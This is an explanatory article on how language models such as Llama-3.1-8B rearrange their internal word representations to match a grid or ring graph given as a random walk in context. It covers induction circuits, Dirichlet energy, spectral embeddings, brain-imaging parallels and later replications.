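# How language models rearrange word representations to match a graph given in context

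## What was known before, and the terms needed

When a large language model reads a long run of ordinary words in which each word neighbors the last on some hidden grid, its internal vectors for those words become arranged roughly like the grid. This arrangement comes from the text the model is reading, since nothing in everyday English puts "milk" next to "sand". *Structured In-Context Task Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024) first reported the effect at a workshop in December 2024, and *ICLR* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave the full account. The second title abbreviates "in-context learning of representations" and is also the name of a machine-learning conference. Researchers still disagree about what produces the arrangement and whether the model uses it.

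### Inside the model

Language models process text as tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word and the space before it often form a single token. The grid experiments use only words like this, so "word" and "token" are interchangeable here. At each position, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. This vector starts out the same for every occurrence of a word, and each layer then computes something and adds the result to it. Llama-3.1-8B, the Meta model that Park and colleagues mainly used, has 32 layers, and its vectors are 4,096 numbers long. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from one position to another. At a given position, a head assigns weights to that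 position and the earlier ones (it "attends" to them), takes a weighted average of their vectors, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in every layer, 1,024 in all.

The vector for "apple" at position 900 differs from the one at position 12 because different words came before it. To get one vector per word, experimenters average the word's vectors over its recent occurrences at one chosen layer. This average is called the mean token representation. A model's "map" of the grid is the set of sixteen such averages, one for each word.

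Researchers can't plot sixteen points in 4,096 dimensions directly, so they use principal component analysis (PCA). The method finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the principal components. Plotting each word by its position along the first two gives a flat picture, but sixteen points can vary along fifteen independent directions, so the plot can miss a pattern that lies in, for example, the third and fourth components. Even a pattern that appears in the plot may account for only a modest share of how the vectors differ.

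### A grid of words

A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which have an edge between them. In the standard experiment the nodes are sixteen words in a 4×4 square, and edges join horizontal and vertical neighbors but not diagonal ones. ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 re-examination of the finding, lists the words and gives the opening of a sample walk over them: apple, bird, milk, sand, sun, plane, opera. The experimenters choose the arrangement without regard to meaning. One arrangement that permits this walk would be:

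```
apple   bird    milk    sand
house   opera   plane   sun
car     egg     math    rock
box     mango   phone   code
```

The grid has 24 edges, 12 horizontal and 12 vertical. A node's degree is its number of neighbors. The four corners have degree 2, the eight other words on the border have degree 3, and the four in the middle have degree 4, for an average of 3. The adjacency matrix is a 16×16 table with a 1 wherever the row's word and the column's word are neighbors and a 0 elsewhere. Each row adds up to the degree of its word.

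A random walk starts somewhere on the grid and repeatedly moves to a neighbor, chosen with equal probability. From "apple" it goes to "bird" or "house" with probability 1/2 each, and from "opera" it goes to one of four neighbors with probability 1/4 each. Over a long walk, the number of visits to a word is proportional to its degree (its number of neighbors), so the middle words appear twice as often as the corner words. In a walk of 1,400 words, the length used in the re-examination, a middle word appears about 117 times and a corner word about 58 times. The model receives only the sequence of words, with no picture of the grid and no instruction.

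In-context graph tracing is the task of naming a valid next word. The usual score, rule-following accuracy, is the total probability that the model gives to the true neighbors of the current word. Suppose a model has learned that only these sixteen words occur, but not how they are arranged, and so gives each a probability of 1/16. It would score 2/16 at a corner, 3/16 elsewhere on the border, and 4/16 in the middle. The average over the grid is 3/16, or 18.8%, which is the chance level. Weighting the words by how often a walk visits them raises it slightly, to 19.8%. A model that still gives some probability to other words in its vocabulary can score below chance.

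A model could get a perfect score by remembering only one neighbor of each word. At "apple", for example, it would get full credit for putting all its probability on "bird", just as it would for splitting the probability between "bird" and "house".

### Learning from context, and the circuit that copies

In-context learning is improvement that comes from the text a model is reading, with no change to its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of measuring it. The first is to give the model a few worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and check whether it can do the next one. The second is to compare how well the model predicts tokens late in a text with how well it predicts early ones. Graph tracing fits the second, since the question is how accuracy rises as the walk gets longer.

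The best-understood mechanism for this kind of learning is the induction circuit, which completes repeated pairs. Given "apple bird … apple", it uses two kinds of attention head to make "bird" more likely as the next word. Olsson's group at Anthropic found the circuit in small two-layer models before 2022, and their 2022 paper gave the definition that later work relies on.

When "bird" first appears, right after "apple", a previous-token head attends one position back and copies information about "apple" into the residual stream at "bird". The stream there now encodes both "bird" itself and, roughly, the fact that the previous word was "apple". When "apple" appears again much later, an induction head in a later layer attends from it to positions whose stream encodes a preceding "apple". It therefore attends to "bird" and copies it, which raises the probability of "bird" as the next word.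 The induction head needs the previous-token head's output, so one-layer models cannot have this circuit.

The procedure works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occur together in ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language can't help. Successive words in a random walk are always joined by an edge of the grid, so copying what followed a word last time always gives a legal move. The re-examination argues that models trace graphs in this way. In a 1,400-word walk, they would have about 29 examples of each move to copy, counting the two directions along each of the 24 edges as separate moves.

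Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, a much broader claim. They followed 34 transformers through training and saw the heads form in the same narrow window in which in-context learning improved sharply. They also had causal evidence for small models without feed-forward layers, but described their evidence for large models as mainly correlational. The broader claim has not held up well since. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with one billion parameters while ignoring its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted, nearly a third of the training text. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of an otherwise identical model trained normally. Yet it learned tasks whose answers do not appear in the context, such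 as naming a country's capital, at about the same point in training. It did better on more than half of these tasks where the two models differed significantly. These results don't contradict the narrower claim that induction circuits recall pairs seen earlier in a text, which is the claim that matters for graph tracing.

### What researchers expected before December 2024

Most earlier work traced the geometry of word vectors to pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Words with related roles in that text get related vectors. Researchers had found directions in models that correspond to truthfulness and toxicity, tree-like arrangements for concepts that form hierarchies, and a circle for the days of the week. Models trained on artificial data also had internal arrangements that reflected the process that generated the data. A model's semantic prior is the layout it learned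 in pretraining.

Research on in-context learning, meanwhile, mostly studied behavior, such as how accuracy rises with the number of examples and what happens when there are hundreds or thousands of them. Two groups, one led by Eric Todd and the other by Roee Hendel, went further in 2023 and showed that one can extract a vector from a few examples, add it to the model's activations on a new input, and get the model to perform the task without the examples. But such a vector represents the task as a whole. As far as Park and colleagues knew, nobody had examined whether context could rearrange the representations of individual words relative to one another.

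The paper gives the example of a new product called "strawberry". A person who hears about it stops thinking of fruit for the rest of the conversation. A model may well produce sensible sentences about the product too, but that doesn't show whether its vector for "strawberry" has moved or whether the vector is unchanged and another part of the model handles the new meaning.

### Hidden graphs in the human brain

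Neuroscientists had already run a similar experiment on people. In *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017) showed 23 volunteers pictures of everyday objects. They randomly assigned each volunteer's twelve objects to the nodes of a graph and ordered the pictures by a random walk on it, constrained so that the same object did not return too soon. The volunteers knew nothing about the graph. They pressed one of two buttons to indicate which way round each object appeared, for twelve blocks of 133 pictures.

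The next day they lay in a brain scanner and saw seven of the twelve objects, now in an order unrelated to the graph. The measurement relied on adaptation, which means that a brain region responds more weakly to an item if it has just responded to one that it represents similarly. If a region held a map of the graph, its response to an object should grow with the number of links between that object and the one shown just before. The entorhinal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus and is better known for mapping physical space, showed this pattern. The number of links predicted the response even when the analysis controlled for how close together in time the two objects had appeared in training, and closeness in time had no significant effect of its own.

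Garvert and colleagues then treated the average response to each pair of objects as a distance and placed the seven objects on a plane to match those distances. The distances on the plane correlated with the true link distances at r = 0.65. Only 0.28% of randomly rewired graphs fit as well or better. When asked, none of the volunteers reported noticing any structure in the sequences.

A measure that counts every route between two objects, and discounts the long ones, described the signal better than plain link distance did. If A is the graph's adjacency matrix, the entries of Aⁿ count the n-step routes between each pair of nodes, and the measure adds up A, A²/2, A³/6 and so on. Objects connected by many short routes therefore count as close. A separate group of 26 people pressed buttons more slowly when the preceding object was further away by this measure, so the hidden graph affected their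 behavior even though the task did not require them to use it.

Single neurons show a similar effect. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* (Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from 17 epilepsy patients, who had electrodes in place for clinical reasons, as they watched random walks over a graph of six pictures. Some neurons that had at first favored one picture began to respond more strongly to its neighbors on the graph and less strongly to the picture itself. The preference for neighbors persisted after the walks, when the pictures came in an order that did not follow the graph.

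Two studies examined how much such maps depend on the particular objects in them. Baram, Nili and colleagues (2026), in *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, taught people two graphs of the same shape, with the same objects in different places. They found no representation of the shared shape in the first scanning session, but did find one in another session at least a day later. Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex*, found activity patterns that carried over between hexagonal grids of different sizes with different pictures, but saw no clear sign of this for graphs made of clusters.

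Park and colleagues describe the picture experiments as a visual analog of their own task, with very similar results. An important difference in design is when the measurement happens. Garvert's and Tacikowski's groups tested for the map while showing the objects in an order unrelated to the graph, so the object shown just before another was no longer a reliable guide to its neighbors.

 Park and colleagues read their vectors off the walk itself, where the word just before is always a neighbor.

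Park and colleagues took the idea for their experiment from conceptual role semantics, a philosophical theory that a representation gets its meaning from the part it plays in perception, thought and decision. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block, 1997) lists papers by Gilbert Harman among the theory's main contemporary sources. On this view, a word that takes on a new role also takes on, in some sense, a new meaning. Park and colleagues tested whether a model's representation of the word would change to match.

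## The first experiment, December 2024: words laid out as a grid or a ring

Park and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words generated from a 4×4 grid, a ring of ten words and a honeycomb lattice of thirty. For all three graphs, a two-dimensional plot of the words' mean token representations came to resemble the graph as the sequences got longer. Other researchers have since reproduced the effect, including on newer models. However, the plots depend on which vectors are averaged and which directions are shown, and the accompanying numerical measure is easy to misread.

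### Words and sequences

For the grid, Park and colleagues chose unrelated words common enough for the model to already have a settled meaning for each, which the context then has to compete with. The ten words on the ring are all fruits and vegetables: apple, banana, carrot, fig, grape, lettuce, onion, orange, pear and tomato. They are more closely related than "milk" and "math", but nothing about them suggests a circular order.

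The model reads a random walk on the grid, but for the ring, the experimenters repeatedly picked two neighboring words at random and added them to the sequence, which might begin "apple banana orange onion fig carrot grape lettuce". Only every second step, the one within a pair, has to follow an edge of the ring. The step from one pair to the next, such as "banana" to "orange", joins neighbors with probability 2/10. Overall, about 60% of the words in a ring sequence come right after one of their neighbors, compared with every word after the first in a grid sequence. After the first word of a pair, such as "apple", the next word must be one of its two neighbors, but after the second, any of the ten words can follow.

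Sampling pairs makes a short sequence more likely to include every word. A random walk on a ring of ten words takes 45 steps on average to visit them all, so a stretch of 50 words could easily miss some. But the result doesn't depend on sampling pairs. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) used a random walk on a ring of sixteen words, and the vectors from Llama-3.1-8B formed part of a ring after 200 words and a clear one after 1,400.

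### From vectors to a plot

To draw the grid at a given context length, Park and colleagues fixed an arrangement of the words and generated sixteen walks over it, one starting from each word. They ran the model on all sixteen and, at a chosen layer, kept the residual-stream vectors from the last 50 positions of each walk (800 vectors in total), or from all positions if the walk was shorter. They averaged the vectors for each word and plotted the sixteen means along their first two principal components.

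The 50-word window leaves out vectors that the model computed before it had read much of the walk. But 50 words from a single walk aren't enough, because a corner word appears only about twice among them, and sometimes not at all. Across sixteen walks, a corner word contributes about 33 vectors and a word in the middle of the grid about 67.

The experimenters calculated the averages, and no position in the model holds the mean vector for "apple". The individual vectors could be widely scattered around each mean even when a plot of the means looks tidy.

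### What the plots show

The main grid plots show layer 26 of the model's 32 after 200, 400 and 1,400 words, and the grid takes shape as the walk gets longer. Park and colleagues also plotted every second layer from 0 to 30 for both the grid and the honeycomb, and the structure is clearest in the deeper layers.

In the ring experiment, the arrangement of the word representations reflects pretrained meaning in earlier layers and the ring in later ones. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" are close together, as expected for two fruits. By layer 26 they are almost opposite each other, as they are on the ring. They are also more clearly opposite at a context length of 400 than at 100.

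In the plotted grid, the middle takes up more room than it would in a regular grid, and the outer words crowd together. Park and colleagues attribute this to frequency, since a walk visits the four middle words most often. The later section on the theory of repeated averaging also discusses this distortion.

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on four other models to check that the effect was not specific to one model. These were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (a version of the main model trained to follow instructions), and Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The results were similar, but the ring was harder to find. For the grid and the honeycomb, they plotted the last layer of each model. For the ring, they plotted layers 14, 10, 16 and 20 respectively. In Llama-3.2-1B, the ring lies in the second and third components, so the standard plot of the first two would not have shown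 it.

A ring that appears in components 2 and 3 still counts as a ring, but an experimenter looking for one has many plots to choose from. Ten points can vary in nine independent directions, which gives 36 pairs of components at every layer, and some of those plots may look vaguely circular by chance. Park and colleagues acknowledge that low-dimensional plots can mislead, and they backed theirs up with a measure that doesn't require choosing which components to plot.

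### Dirichlet energy

Dirichlet energy is the sum of the squared distances between the representations of neighboring words:

E = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the mean token representation of word i at some layer, and ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between the representations of words i and j over all 4,096 dimensions. Aᵢⱼ is the pair's entry in the adjacency matrix, so only neighbors contribute to the energy. The energy is lower when neighbors' representations are closer together. A squared distance is a sum over dimensions, so the total energy is the sum of the energies of the individual dimensions.

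The formula runs over ordered pairs, so it counts each edge twice, once as apple–bird and once as bird–apple. In an appendix, Park and colleagues use an equivalent expression that counts each edge once, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues multiply by ½ to correct for the double counting. The choice changes every value by a factor of two but doesn't affect comparisons as long as the same convention is used throughout. The example below counts each edge once.

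Take a ring of four words, apple–fig–pear–onion, with a fourth edge from onion back to apple. Place them at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, either in order or with fig and pear swapped:

```
in order            swapped
apple    fig        apple    pear
onion    pear       onion    fig
```

In the first layout, every edge of the ring is a side of the square, so the energy is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. In the second, apple–fig and pear–onion are diagonals, each with a squared length of 1² + 1² = 2, while fig–pear and onion–apple are still sides, so the energy is 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6.

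Energy also falls when all the points move closer together, whatever their arrangement. Halving the swapped square's side length lowers its energy to 1.5, below the 4 of the correct layout. If all four words sit at a single point, the energy is zero, the lowest possible value, but the ring is gone. Park and colleagues call this the trivial solution. They note that the model can't have adopted it, because the plots show the words at distinct positions and the energy never reaches zero. That rules out a complete collapse, but the points could still have moved closer together.

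To correct for size, Park and colleagues also calculated a standardized energy, after subtracting the mean from the representations and dividing by their standard deviation. In the four-word example this gives 16 for the correct layout and 24 for the swapped one, whatever the size of the square, and the trivial solution would mean dividing by zero. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the energy by the sum of squared distances over all pairs of words, neighbors or not. It also uses a second measure, distance correlation, which compares the distance between two words in the model with their distance in the graph. A layout scores higher on this measure for keeping distant words apart as well as for keeping neighbors together.

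| Layout of the four words | Energy | Energy ÷ total for all pairs | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 4 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Fig and pear swapped | 6 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Swapped, at half the size | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| All at one point | 0 | undefined | undefined |

(The last column takes the number of links between two words as their distance in the graph. Placing the words at random would give 0.67 on average in the third column.)

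In Park and colleagues' grid plots, the points span about 1 unit at layer 0 and about 30 units at layer 30, so raw energies can't be compared across layers. Park and colleagues describe the standardized curves as qualitatively similar to the raw ones but noisier, especially for the rings. Within a layer, the standardized curves also vary much less. For Llama-3.1-8B on the grid, the energy axis runs from 0.01 to 0.05 before standardization, a severalfold change, and from 0.09 to 0.13 after it, a change of about a third. Much of the original fall therefore probably came from the sixteen points drawing closer together overall, and a smaller part from neighbors drawing closer than other pairs.

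Kowalyshyn and colleagues found that the energy didn't fall as the context grew, even though the ring became much clearer in the plot. They divided the energy by the overall spread of the vectors, giving more weight to words with more neighbors. On this scale, sixteen words placed at random would score about 1.07 on average, and a lower score means a better match to the graph. The model's words scored 0.785 in short contexts and 0.828, give or take 0.076, after 1,400 words. Neighbors were thus closer than chance at both lengths, but the longer context brought no improvement over all 4,096 dimensions. A plot shows only two directions, so a ring can emerge there while the total hardly changes.

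### The order of events

Park and colleagues also tracked rule-following accuracy, the total probability that the model gives to true neighbors. On the ring of ten, the chance level is 20%. In October 2026, Kapl, Maile and colleagues applied the same score to 3×3 and 4×4 word grids in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, but they didn't look at the layout of the representations.

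Park and colleagues plotted Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, and the energy at its layers 18 and 30, against context length. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. They found the same order in all five models and on all three graphs. They concluded that the model learns the structure of the graph first, and that this reorganization of its word representations allows it to predict valid next words.

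The order is consistent with that conclusion but far from proves it. A single process could lower the energy first and raise accuracy after a little more context, even if the layout itself had no effect on accuracy. A better test is to change the representations and see how the predictions change. A later section covers attempts to do this.

The timing of the energy minimum is also hard to reconcile with the plots. For a sixteen-word grid, Park and colleagues' curve fit puts the start of the steep climb at about 26 words, and the energy minimum comes before that, when the model has seen each word once or twice on average. A recognizable grid takes far longer to appear. In ICLR Blogposts' re-examination, it becomes clearly visible only after many words, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues saw only part of their ring after 200 words. So the energy minimum must mark something other than the map's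 appearance in the plots. It may mark the general shrinkage suggested by the standardized curves, which would have little to do with the shape of the graph.

### Replications

The basic grid result on Llama-3.1-8B is easy to reproduce. The re-examination found the grid at layer 26 after averaging word representations over the last 200 positions of a 1,400-word walk, whereas Park and colleagues had averaged over 50 positions. Accuracy reached about 90% after roughly 1,000 words.

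In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, the blogger jackransome changed the averaging differently, using the last four occurrences of each word and leaving out words that had not yet appeared. This keeps the number of vectors per word constant, and the plots were more stable. The grid appeared again over a 900-word walk, as did several other graph shapes, one of which looked like a three-dimensional object projected onto the page.

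In the same post, jackransome compared the planes in which the grid appeared over ten runs. The first two components pointed in much the same directions each time if the words and their places stayed the same, but the planes were barely related if the same words changed places, which jackransome had not expected. This result counts against the idea that the model uses one fixed plane to represent every graph it is given.

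*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence from a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, and a larger graph, a 6×6 grid of 36 words. As the context of walks over the grid grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the model increasingly favored true neighbors over other words. The researchers tested it on five-word walks, and neither the walks nor any four-word run within them had appeared in the context. Single steps could still have appeared, so a model that only remembered pairs of words could have done well. The researchers measured how straight a path the vectors follow from one word to the next, but did not check whether the vectors for the 36 words formed a grid.

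The broadest replication is by Lepori and colleagues, who tested instruction-trained versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They presented 4×4 and 5×5 grids as walks, and straight lines of 16 and 25 words as random pairs of neighbors. In general, the representations matched the graph better as the context grew. For example, with Gemma-3-12B on a 5×5 grid, normalized energy fell and distance correlation rose across 50 random placements of the words.

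One exception was OLMo 2 on the sixteen-word line, where the structure formed quickly and then collapsed as the context continued. Gemma-3-4B also behaved less regularly on the 5×5 grid, although its distance correlation still rose. Lepori and colleagues looked for the context length at which each model's late layers matched each graph best. When the sequence formed the start of the model's reply, the best length ranged from 100 for OLMo 2 on the 4×4 grid to 1,550 for Gemma-3-12B on the 5×5 grid. The best length could depend heavily on the prompt format. For OLMo 2 on the sixteen-word line, it was 150 when the sequence was in the model's reply and 1,400 when it was in the user's message.

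## The first explanation: energy minimization

To explain the layout, Park and colleagues proposed that the model lowers the Dirichlet energy of its word representations as it reads, as if it were searching for positions that keep neighbors on the hidden graph close together. They supported this with a theorem showing that the lowest-energy layout is a recognizable drawing of the graph, as long as the words don't collapse to a single point. Plots of the model's representations resemble these drawings, but processes unrelated to minimizing energy can produce similar plots.

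Park and colleagues state a much stronger version of the hypothesis informally than formally. Informally, they suggest that the model runs an internal energy minimization process to find the right structure. Formally, they claim only that the energy at a given layer falls as the context gets longer. That would be true of any process that draws neighbors together, whether or not anything in the model computes an energy. That weaker claim may not hold in general, since Kowalyshyn and colleagues saw no fall on their ring of sixteen words after correcting for overall spread.

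### The link to implicit optimization

The bolder version builds on earlier claims that in-context learning is a hidden form of optimization. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A trained model's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, but its layers might perform an equivalent calculation on the examples in the prompt.

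Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that this is possible for linear regression. They found weights for a single, simplified attention layer that make its output change exactly as one step of gradient descent on the prompt's examples would. When they trained such layers on regression problems, the layers either learned those weights or made very similar predictions to a layer that had them. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, studied models that predict the next item in artificial sequences. They found evidence that the models fit a small internal predictor by reducing its squared error over all the steps so far. Each new item adds a term to that error, so this is the closest precedent for a quantity that a model minimizes as its context grows.

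Other work treats the model's layers as the steps of the optimization. *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* (Yang, Huang and Wipf, 2022) constructs an energy from the distances between the vectors at all pairs of positions, plus a penalty on the vectors' size, and proves that a form of attention never raises it. The main derivation assumes symmetric weight matrices, which trained transformers need not have. Yongyi Yang, the first author, later worked out the energy theory for Park and colleagues. *YuriiFormer* (2026) develops this view further by treating attention layers and feed-forward layers as gradient steps on two different energies.

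None of this carries over directly to graph tracing. In regression, a lower error means better predictions, but Dirichlet energy does not measure prediction error, and reducing it to zero would make the words indistinguishable. The 2022 energy covers every pair of positions and falls from layer to layer, whereas Park and colleagues' energy is supposed to fall with context length at a fixed layer and depends on a graph that the model never receives.

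The model would have to infer the edges from the walk, and the early part of the walk doesn't cover them all. A walk needs at least 28 words to cross all 24 edges of the 4×4 grid, because eight of the words have three neighbors, which forces the walk to retrace some edges. In Park and colleagues' results, the energy reaches its minimum before about 26 words, so if the model was minimizing energy by then, it was doing so on an incomplete graph.

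It is also uncertain whether ordinary language models learn in context by gradient descent at all. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model trained on ordinary text. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order, but the model's predictions on a news classification task varied when the researchers put the same eight examples in ten different orders. They also calculated that the weights constructed in 2022 would require more than 99.99% of the entries in some of LLaMA's matrices to be zero, far more than they found. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

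### Writing the energy as a matrix

The theorem is easier to follow with the energy in matrix form. Take one dimension at a time and let x be a pattern, meaning a list with one number for each word. Let D be the table with the words' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting the adjacency matrix A gives the graph Laplacian, L = D − A. For the four-word ring in the previous section, it is:

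```
         apple   fig   pear   onion
apple      2     −1      0     −1
fig       −1      2     −1      0
pear       0     −1      2     −1
onion     −1      0     −1      2
```

An edge between words i and j contributes (xᵢ − xⱼ)² = xᵢ² + xⱼ² − 2xᵢxⱼ to the energy. Now add up the contributions of all the edges. The term xᵢ² appears once for every edge at word i, so the squares add up to xᵀDx. The products add up to −xᵀAx, since A lists each edge twice. The energy is therefore:

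E(x) = xᵀDx − xᵀAx = xᵀLx

This counts each edge once. In the correctly ordered square, the horizontal positions are 0 for apple and onion and 1 for fig and pear. Multiplying these positions by L gives −1 for apple and onion and 1 for fig and pear. Multiplying each result by that word's position and adding the products gives 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The vertical positions also contribute 2, which gives the total of 4 found earlier.

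### The lowest-energy patterns

Shrinking a pattern lowers its energy, so Park and colleagues compare only patterns of the same size, those whose squared values add up to 1. The first energy minimizer, z⁽¹⁾, is the pattern with the lowest energy under this condition. It gives every word the same value and has zero energy. Each later minimizer has the lowest energy among patterns of this size that are orthogonal to all the earlier minimizers. Two patterns are orthogonal if multiplying their values at each word and adding up the products gives zero. Because z⁽¹⁾ has the same value at every word, the values of each later minimizer must add up to zero, so some are positive and others are negative.

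These minimizers are eigenvectors of L. Multiplying an eigenvector by L multiplies all its values by the same number, the eigenvalue, which for patterns of this size is also the energy. Low-energy patterns are also called low-frequency patterns because they change gradually from neighbor to neighbor. Mathematicians have long drawn graphs using the spectral embedding, which takes z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾ as the horizontal and vertical coordinates.

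Suppose ten words form a ring, numbered 0 to 9 in order, and word j has the value cos(36° × j). The values of any word's two neighbors then add up to 2 cos 36° times its own. Multiplying by L doubles each value and subtracts the neighbors' values, which leaves the original value times 2 − 2 cos 36° = 0.382, the eigenvalue. The sine pattern, sin(36° × j), has the same eigenvalue. *Eigenvectors of graph Laplacians* (2023) gives a general formula for rings that agrees with this result, and shows that no other non-constant pattern has lower energy. With the cosine as one coordinate and the sine as the other, the ten words lie on a circle in the right order, 36 degrees apart.

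The next pair of patterns goes around twice as fast and has an energy of 1.382. Plotting that pair would put each word at the same point as the word opposite it on the ring. The highest-energy pattern alternates between positive and negative from word to word and has an energy of 4.

**The 4×4 grid.** Start with a single row of four words. By the formula for such a line in *Evolution of Conditional Entropy for Diffusion Dynamics on Graphs* (2025), its lowest non-constant pattern has an eigenvalue of 2(1 − cos 45°) = 0.586, and its values are the cosines of 22.5°, 67.5°, 112.5° and 157.5°. Repeating the pattern in all four rows adds no energy, because vertical neighbors then have equal values. The same pattern running down the columns also has an eigenvalue of 0.586, and these are the grid's two lowest non-constant patterns. Using them as coordinates, and choosing the signs so that "apple"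 is at the top left, gives:

```
                 column 1   column 2   column 3   column 4
horizontal        −0.924     −0.383      0.383      0.924

                  row 1      row 2      row 3      row 4
vertical           0.924      0.383     −0.383     −0.924
```

In the arrangement shown earlier, "apple" is at (−0.924, 0.924), "bird" at (−0.383, 0.924) and "opera" at (−0.383, 0.383). Dividing every value by √8 gives the patterns the required size. The gap between the two middle columns is 0.765, and the outer gaps are each 0.541, so even the ideal drawing is stretched in the middle. Park and colleagues attributed the wide middle in the model's plots to how often the walk visits each word, but some stretching would occur without that effect.

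The two patterns have equal energy, so any rotation of the pair has the same energy. A grid rotated so that one corner points down is therefore as good a spectral embedding as an upright one. The ring's sine and cosine patterns also have equal energy, but rotating a ring only changes where each word is on the circle.

### From low energy to principal components

Park and colleagues' theorem explains why the principal components in the plots should be the patterns with the lowest energy. It requires the words to stay spread out in several directions, by different minimum amounts. Meeting this requirement with as little energy as possible means putting the largest spread in the lowest-energy pattern, the next largest in the next lowest, and so on.

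Let H be the table of mean token representations, with one row for each word. Singular value decomposition breaks H into a sum of parts, H = Σₖ σₖuₖvₖᵀ. Each part consists of a pattern uₖ over the words, a direction vₖ in the model's 4,096-dimensional space and a strength σₖ, called a singular value. The patterns are orthogonal to one another, and so are the directions. Park and colleagues' non-degeneracy condition requires the s largest singular values, in decreasing order, to be at least ε₁ > ε₂ > … > εₛ > 0. By the theorem, if H has the lowest energy these minimums allow, its principal components are z⁽²⁾, z⁽³⁾ and so on, in that order.

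The proof starts from the fact that the energy of H splits into the energies of its parts:

E(H) = Σₖ σₖ² E(uₖ)

Making a part stronger can never lower the total, so each strength can sit at its minimum and any part without one can vanish. It remains to choose the patterns. Suppose there are three parts with minimum strengths of 3, 2 and 1. Their energy is 9E(u₁) + 4E(u₂) + E(u₃), which equals:

5E(u₁) + 3[E(u₁) + E(u₂)] + [E(u₁) + E(u₂) + E(u₃)]

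A 1949 theorem by Ky Fan implies that the first m energy minimizers have the lowest total energy possible for m orthogonal patterns of this size. Choosing z⁽¹⁾, z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾ therefore makes the first term and both brackets as small as possible at once. For the ring of ten words, the total is 9 × 0 + 4 × 0.382 + 1 × 0.382 = 1.91.

The constant pattern is now the strongest part, but it would be useless as a coordinate. PCA removes it by first subtracting the average vector from every word's vector. This does not change the other patterns, because their values already add up to zero. The first two principal components are therefore z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾. In the example, their strengths of 2 and 1 would make the ring an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. If the strengths were nearly equal, the ring would be nearly a circle.

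One of the s parts always goes to the constant pattern, so the argument yields s − 1 components, one fewer than Park and colleagues state. The plots need only three parts, so this doesn't affect them. Where patterns have equal energy, as on the ring and the grid, the theorem determines the components only up to a rotation.

### How well the model's layout matches

Park and colleagues compared the model's first two principal components with the spectral coordinates. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation, and ignored its sign because a principal component's sign is arbitrary.

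| Graph | Component 1 and z⁽²⁾ | Component 2 and z⁽³⁾ | Average for random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.21 |
| Ring | 0.942 | 0.930 | 0.27 |
| Honeycomb | 0.745 | 0.755 | 0.15 |

(The last column is calculated for 16, 10 and 30 words, using patterns whose values add up to zero.)

All six values are far above chance. The square of each cosine is the share of one pattern's variation that the other accounts for. This share is about 90% for the grid, 86–89% for the ring and only 56–57% for the honeycomb. The grid and honeycomb figures come from the model's last layer. The ring figures come from layer 10, which Park and colleagues chose because the ring is visible there, so they don't indicate how well a typical layer would match.

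Rotation makes the values harder to interpret. A perfect grid rotated 45 degrees from the chosen coordinates would score only 0.71 on both components. Park and colleagues don't state how they chose the rotation for tied patterns. The honeycomb's lower scores may mean that its layout matches less well, but a perfect honeycomb rotated by about 42 degrees would score nearly the same. Comparing the plane of the first two components with the plane of z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾ would distinguish these explanations, since rotating a pair of patterns doesn't change the plane they span.

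### Problems with the explanation

The theorem depends on the minimum strengths, which Park and colleagues assume rather than derive from the model. Without these minimums, the lowest-energy layout puts every word at the same point. It's reasonable to expect the words to stay apart, because the model must distinguish them to predict well, but this doesn't explain why they should keep a minimum spread in several directions and otherwise move as close together as possible.

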